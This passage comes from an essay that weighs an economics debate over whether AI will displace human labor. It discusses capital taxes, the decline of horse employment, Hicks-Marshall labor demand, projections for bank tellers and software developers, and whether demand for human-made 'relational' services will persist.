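Scarce compute also affects who can compete. Patel points out that a newcomer without revenue has to bid for chips against labs whose better models earn more per chip. A lab also pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, which favors the largest labs.

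Data is also AI capital, but unlike a chip, it doesn't wear out, and one company can train on it without using it up. So its owner can charge a scarcity price only by keeping others from using it. If rivals can't build a good model without an incumbent's data, that data is a barrier to entry, and no amount of saving will compete the profit away. The profit shrinks if they can use other data or better methods. Albrecht doesn't treat data separately from other capital in his January post, but his 2025 op-ed on the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests he thinks entry is feasible.

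### Who pays a tax on capital

A tax falls hardest on whoever can't avoid it. Albrecht argues that in the long run savers can avoid a capital tax by saving less. If they insist on the same after-tax return, the pre-tax return has to rise, and firms can afford that only by paying lower wages. Global coordination would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but savers could still save less.

Suppose capital earns 40% of income and the government taxes that income at 10%. The return before tax has to rise by about 11%. Since labor's share is one and a half times capital's, wages fall by about 7%. Workers lose about 4% of output, and the tax raises about 4% of output. If the government gives the revenue to workers, they recover most of their loss. The tax's effect on workers therefore depends heavily on how the government uses the revenue, which Albrecht says little about.

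Albrecht claims that easy substitution makes workers' losses worse. The table shows the long-run effects of the same tax under a constant-elasticity production function, with a starting capital share of 40% in each case.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in capital | Fall in wages | Workers' loss (% of original output) | Revenue (% of original output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
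| 1 | 16% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 29% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

When substitution is easier, the tax reduces capital much more but wages slightly less. Its revenue shrinks faster than the wage loss, so it would cover nearly all of what workers lose at an elasticity of 0.5 but only about two-thirds at 5. Albrecht therefore has a point that the tax works badly when substitution is easy, but for a different reason from the one he gives.

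All of this assumes that capital has had time to adjust. While chip factories are running at full capacity, the supply of compute can't respond much, so a tax would fall mostly on the owners of compute. That may not last long. Trammell and Patel note that investors can move capital just by putting new investment elsewhere. At a 5% interest rate, it takes them around a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country, but at 100% it takes a year.

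They also concede that the main drawback of taxing capital is that it will be "much more inefficient than today", because in an economy that grows by accumulating machines, less saving means permanently slower growth. In the example with an 8% hurdle, growth approaches 8% a year if savers have logarithmic utility, a standard assumption. A 10% tax cuts that to 6.4%, which leaves the economy about a third smaller after 30 years than it would be without the tax.

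Trammell and Patel would accept this because they are concerned with who owns the capital, which Albrecht sets aside when he measures inequality by labor's share. In the US, the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded stock held by households, and the bottom half own 1%. If almost all income came from capital, and the rich kept saving more and earning higher returns than everyone else, inequality would keep growing even if labor's share stopped changing.

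Even then, governments could tax consumption or land instead of capital, as Albrecht notes, citing the economist Basil Halperin. Trammell and Patel doubt that a land tax would raise enough. They largely agree about a consumption tax. In a note from January 3, before Albrecht's reply, they wrote that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving at all in an economy where output grows in proportion to capital. But they object that ownership would still end up completely concentrated, which they want to prevent for both political and economic reasons.

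Trammell went further in a June 2026 interview with Patel, separating how a government raises money from how it distributes the money. The government could levy a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, buy company shares with the revenue, and give them to everyone. That would spread ownership without penalizing saving, although the government might have to keep buying shares if the rich kept saving more than everyone else.

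## Whether AI replaces human labor or raises the demand for it

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether people might "go the way of horses", which had lost their work to tractors and cars. Edwards (2026) reports that two Goldman Sachs analysts returned to the question in January 2026 and concluded that people should be quite concerned, but not too concerned.

Albrecht gave his own answer on May 7, in *You are not a horse*. Trammell and Patel had reached a zero labor share by letting capital pile up without limit. Albrecht instead asks what people buy with the money AI saves them. The post draws on a working paper that he describes as mostly basic accounting, though neither the newsletter nor ICLE's version gives the paper's title.

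### How horses lost their work

According to Albrecht, the number of horses in the United States grew more than sixfold between 1840 and 1920, to 27.3 million. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms.

The long rise is a problem for optimists, because automation also raised demand for horses for decades, and anyone judging by that record in 1900 would have expected the demand to last. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives several examples from England. A horse towing a canal boat could pull 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, but cheap freight attracted so much new traffic that demand for horses held up. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. But people and goods still had to get to the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

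Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, while AI's lead over people varies from task to task. People can use the new technology, which horses couldn't. People also own the AI, and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

The first reason is the weakest. Early tractors could plow but couldn't cultivate a field of growing crops, and as late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Being hard to replace in some tasks protected horses only until the machines improved. Tabarrok concedes that a leap in robotics could similarly narrow the gap for people. The other two reasons are better, although the third does little to help workers who own no AI unless the owners hire them.

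### How much labor is in a dollar of spending

Albrecht defines the horse outcome strictly, as zero demand for human labor. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck. Demand for labor is zero only if no human works anywhere in the supply chain of anything people buy.

Total labor income then depends on how much people spend, what they spend it on, and how much of each dollar pays for labor. Suppose people spend \$40 on goods, where 30 cents of each dollar goes to workers, and \$60 on services, where 80 cents does. Workers earn \$12 + \$48 = \$60. If AI cuts the workers' share to 15 cents in goods and 60 cents in services, they earn \$42. If people respond by moving half their goods spending to services, workers earn \$51. Total spending would then have to rise by about 18% to bring them back to \$60.

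The horse outcome requires all three channels to go badly at once, which Albrecht considers very unlikely. But even horses didn't meet his definition of that outcome, because people still pay for horse racing and pony rides, work that only horses can do. The US horse population had fallen 85% from its peak by 1960. A similar fall in a workforce of 160 million would leave 24 million people working, and most people who fear the horse outcome would say they had been right.

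### Substitution and scale effects

Employers want labor for the work it does, so their demand for it is a derived demand. A restaurant, for example, wants waiters to take orders and fix mistakes. When AI gets cheaper, firms use less labor per unit of output (the substitution effect), but their prices fall and they sell more (the scale effect).

Albrecht names this decomposition, which comes from the economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall, but doesn't write it out. For a competitive industry that uses only labor and AI, with constant returns to scale and a fixed wage, it is

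$$\frac{\%\text{ change in labor demand}}{\%\text{ change in AI's price}} = s(\sigma - \eta)$$

Here $s$ is AI's share of costs, $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor, and $\eta$ is the elasticity of product demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%.

Suppose AI makes up 20% of costs and its price falls 10%, which makes the product 2% cheaper:

- If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 1.5, firms use 1% less labor per unit and sell 3% more. Labor demand rises 2%.
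- If $\sigma$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.5, firms use 4% less labor per unit and sell 1% more. Labor demand falls 3%.

Albrecht's question about the saved dollar matters most in the second case. In an industry with \$100 of revenue, wages fall by \$2.40, from \$80 to \$77.60. Customers save \$1 of that, and AI suppliers collect the other \$1.40. If they spend all \$2.40 on things with 60 cents of labor in each dollar, workers elsewhere gain about \$1.44. The money is spent elsewhere, as Albrecht says, but workers as a group still lose about \$1. The product is also 2% cheaper, which partly compensates for the loss.

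The formula is accurate only for small changes. If $\sigma$ is above one, AI's share of costs grows as AI gets cheaper, and each further price cut has a larger effect on labor.

Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than excellent AI. In the interview with Seufert, Albrecht mentions the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI might raise productivity a little without enlarging the economy enough to make up for the disruption. Albrecht finds this implausible, because even somewhat productive AI makes the economy bigger. But suppose AI takes over a \$100 job for \$95. The worker loses \$100, and the customer has only \$5 more to spend. If the AI cost \$5 instead, the customer would save \$95 and could hire somebody else with it. The economy grows in both cases, but in the first it grows by too little to pay for another job like the one lost.

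### What happened in earlier rounds of automation

Experiments on single tasks find large productivity gains. In one that Albrecht cites, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a coding task 55.8% faster. Such results don't show whether AI replaces more labor than it creates demand for, so he turns to whole industries.

His first piece of evidence is a comparison of industries grouped by how much software they buy relative to their value added. Workers get 67% of value added in the most software-intensive group and 55% in the least. Albrecht takes this as a sign that heavy software use didn't displace workers. But some industries pay workers a small share because they depend on land or heavy equipment. Isolating the effect of software would require following the same industries before and after they bought it.

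The shift toward services is better evidence because it covers almost a century. In 1929 most consumer spending went to goods. Today about two-thirds goes to services, where employees get a larger share of value added. Machines replaced workers in factories, and consumers spent the savings in sectors that employed more people per dollar. The same may not happen with AI. Services kept their workers partly because machines couldn't do the work, and AI companies are now trying to automate much of it.

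Albrecht also uses the economist James Bessen's histories of textiles, steel and cars. Power looms reduced the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that textile employment rose for decades. It fell once people had about as much cloth as they wanted. Suppose for simplicity that labor is the only cost and a machine doubles output per worker, so the price halves. Employment then rises 41% if the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls 29% if it is 0.5. Albrecht concludes that the useful question is which phase each sector is in, but he doesn't try to answer it.

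Bank tellers, an example from his February post, have gone through both phases. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, but for a long time banks kept opening branches and hiring. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, teller employment has since fallen nearly 30% from its 2010 level, and job postings have dropped by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a 13% decline by 2035, as customers deposit checks by phone, branches close and video kiosks let one teller serve several locations. Albrecht told Seufert that tellers shouldn't stand in for workers overall, which is fair. They are also an outdated example of automation creating jobs in the occupation it automates, because that phase ended years ago.

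Software developers look more favorable, though less so than Albrecht's figure suggests. He puts a projected 17.9% rise in their employment next to a forecast for all jobs from 2024 to 2034. The 17.9% actually comes from the previous edition, covering 2023 to 2033, as Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) shows. The bureau has since lowered it twice:

| Projection period | Projected growth in developer jobs | Source |
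|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 17.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2024–34 | 16% | O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* |
| 2025–35 | 10.2% | Wagedex's *Software Developers* |

Even the latest figure is about three times the average for all occupations. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics can underestimate a technology's effect on jobs. By its own account, it projected a 23.6% fall in jobs for photographic process workers between 2004 and 2014, when digital cameras were already replacing film, but the number fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. Albrecht acknowledges that the bureau's projections could be completely off.

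### Whether people will keep paying for people

All of this history comes from a time when producers needed human labor. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Philip Trammell considers what happens when they don't. Some goods would still require human labor because the human is part of the product, as at a concert. Trammell thinks such goods will probably slow the fall in labor's share of income without stopping it.

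He starts with the best case for labor. Suppose people get satisfaction from machine-made goods $K$ and human services $L$ as follows:

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But the supply of people is fixed, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. Spending moves to services provided by people, and labor's share approaches 100%.

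Trammell's main objection is that this assumes a fixed list of goods. Someone in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars and phones. To represent this, Trammell replaces the first term with $N(1 - e^{-K/N})$, where $N$ rises as new goods appear. In the table, human services stay at one unit, and in the last column $N$ grows in step with $K$.

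| Supply of machine-made goods ($K$) | Labor share, fixed list of goods | Labor share, growing list of goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 33% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 2% |

So a taste for human services can lead to either extreme, depending on how fast new products appear. Trammell's analogy is the original Coca-Cola, which had over half of the US soda market in 1940 and has under a fifth today. Its share fell because rivals kept inventing other drinks, even though it has a loyal following and its maker can restrict supply.

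He adds that other things will be scarce too, such as natural beaches, and that human services take time to enjoy. Many people who prefer a driverless Waymo wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free.

Albrecht takes the argument seriously but replies that new AI products would have to draw spending away from every human-intensive category at once. That is true for labor's share to reach exactly zero, but the surviving categories could still be small.

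Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes the more detailed case for the other side. He expects spending to move toward "relational" goods and services, in which the human is part of what the customer values, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. In 2022, US households in the top fifth by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much higher for categories such as restaurant meals and education. Imas also cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. Albrecht relies on the same estimate because it implies that people moved into services mainly because they got richer and wanted different things.

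The argument draws on experiments about exclusivity. When Imas and Kristof Madarasz told anonymous subjects that a random subset of people would be unable to buy a product, willingness to pay roughly doubled. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid on physical art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-generated prints by 21%.

The difference is real, but art is where buyers care most about who made something. The experiment doesn't show whether patients would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot did the job equally well, or how much of their budget they would spend on human care. Imas notes that relational sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the US. But hospitals today have to hire nurses whether or not patients value the human touch, so that number doesn't show how many workers would keep their jobs if employers didn't have to hire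 people.

Trammell replied in the comments that Imas conflates two ways of getting richer. A rich household in 2022 has more money than a poor one but chooses from the same products, whereas a society that gets richer over centuries also gets new products. The rich have probably spent more on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet performers still get almost none of total spending. Both men cite Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households buy more labor-intensive goods, but that labor's share fell anyway because technology kept creating new uses for capital. Trammell has the stronger argument about labor's share in the distant future. Imas accepts that the share may shrink, and argues only that the relational sector will remain substantial.

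### A small share of a larger economy

Albrecht tries to show how extreme the numbers would have to be. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and the remaining 15% of spending goes to things that are at least 30% human labor. Then labor's share is at least

$$0.15 \times 0.30 = 4.5\%$$

He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is the product of two assumptions, and Trammell disputes one of them, that the 15% survives. If 5% of spending survived and labor made up 10% of it, the bound would be 0.5%. Trammell had already written that a labor share stuck below 5% would leave most of the worries about inequality and inherited wealth in place, as would a larger share that went mostly to a few star entertainers.

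Albrecht argues more convincingly that a falling labor share doesn't have to mean falling pay, as in the growth example with two hurdle rates. If labor's share drops from 60% to 4.5%, output has to grow about 13-fold for workers to earn as much in total as before. That takes nearly 90 years at 3% annual growth. If AI cut the share that much in 20 years, growth would have to average about 14% a year.

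Economic growth can offset a small decline in labor's share of income much more easily than a large one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives two thresholds for the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. More AI lowers labor's share if the elasticity is above one, but it still raises wages if the elasticity is below $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to other capital. If that share is a third, wages rise at any elasticity below 3, with the amount of other capital held fixed. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, similarly prove that in a competitive economy, automation raises wages until labor's share falls to a certain level, and lowers them after that. Both results support Albrecht's claim that wages can rise while labor's share falls, but only within a limited range. Beyond that range, the low-wage objection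 to comparative advantage applies.

Albrecht suspects the economy may be in this range now. AI appears to have hardly moved the share so far. After correcting the US figures for the recent surge in customs duties, the economist Prakken finds no decline since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Job postings and costly errors

If AI is saving money in offices and people are spending it elsewhere, as Albrecht would expect, demand for workers should weaken in the jobs most exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that postings for those jobs fell more than others, but that the decline started in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Albrecht told Seufert that the data were messy, but that the evidence of harm to entry-level workers in exposed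 jobs seemed to be holding up.

Employment figures also reflect both the demand for labor and its supply. Chandar points out in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that AI can change the value of what people would do instead of working, as well as the value of their work. If people get richer and choose shorter hours, employment can fall without anyone becoming obsolete.

Albrecht expects people to keep some jobs because errors in them cost far more than AI saves, as in surgery or aviation. He argues that human-supervised production wins in such work "regardless of how cheap AI becomes". He may be right about price, but the argument leaves out improvements in accuracy. Suppose a doctor charges \$20 to review a prescription, a bad prescription does \$10,000 of harm, and review catches half the errors. If the AI makes a mistake 1% of the time, each review prevents \$50 of harm on average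 and is worth paying for. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, a review prevents only \$5 of harm on average, which is less than the doctor's fee.

Albrecht allows that the balance could change one day "but not soon". He also mentions legal reasons for keeping people in charge, which could still apply after review is no longer worth its cost.
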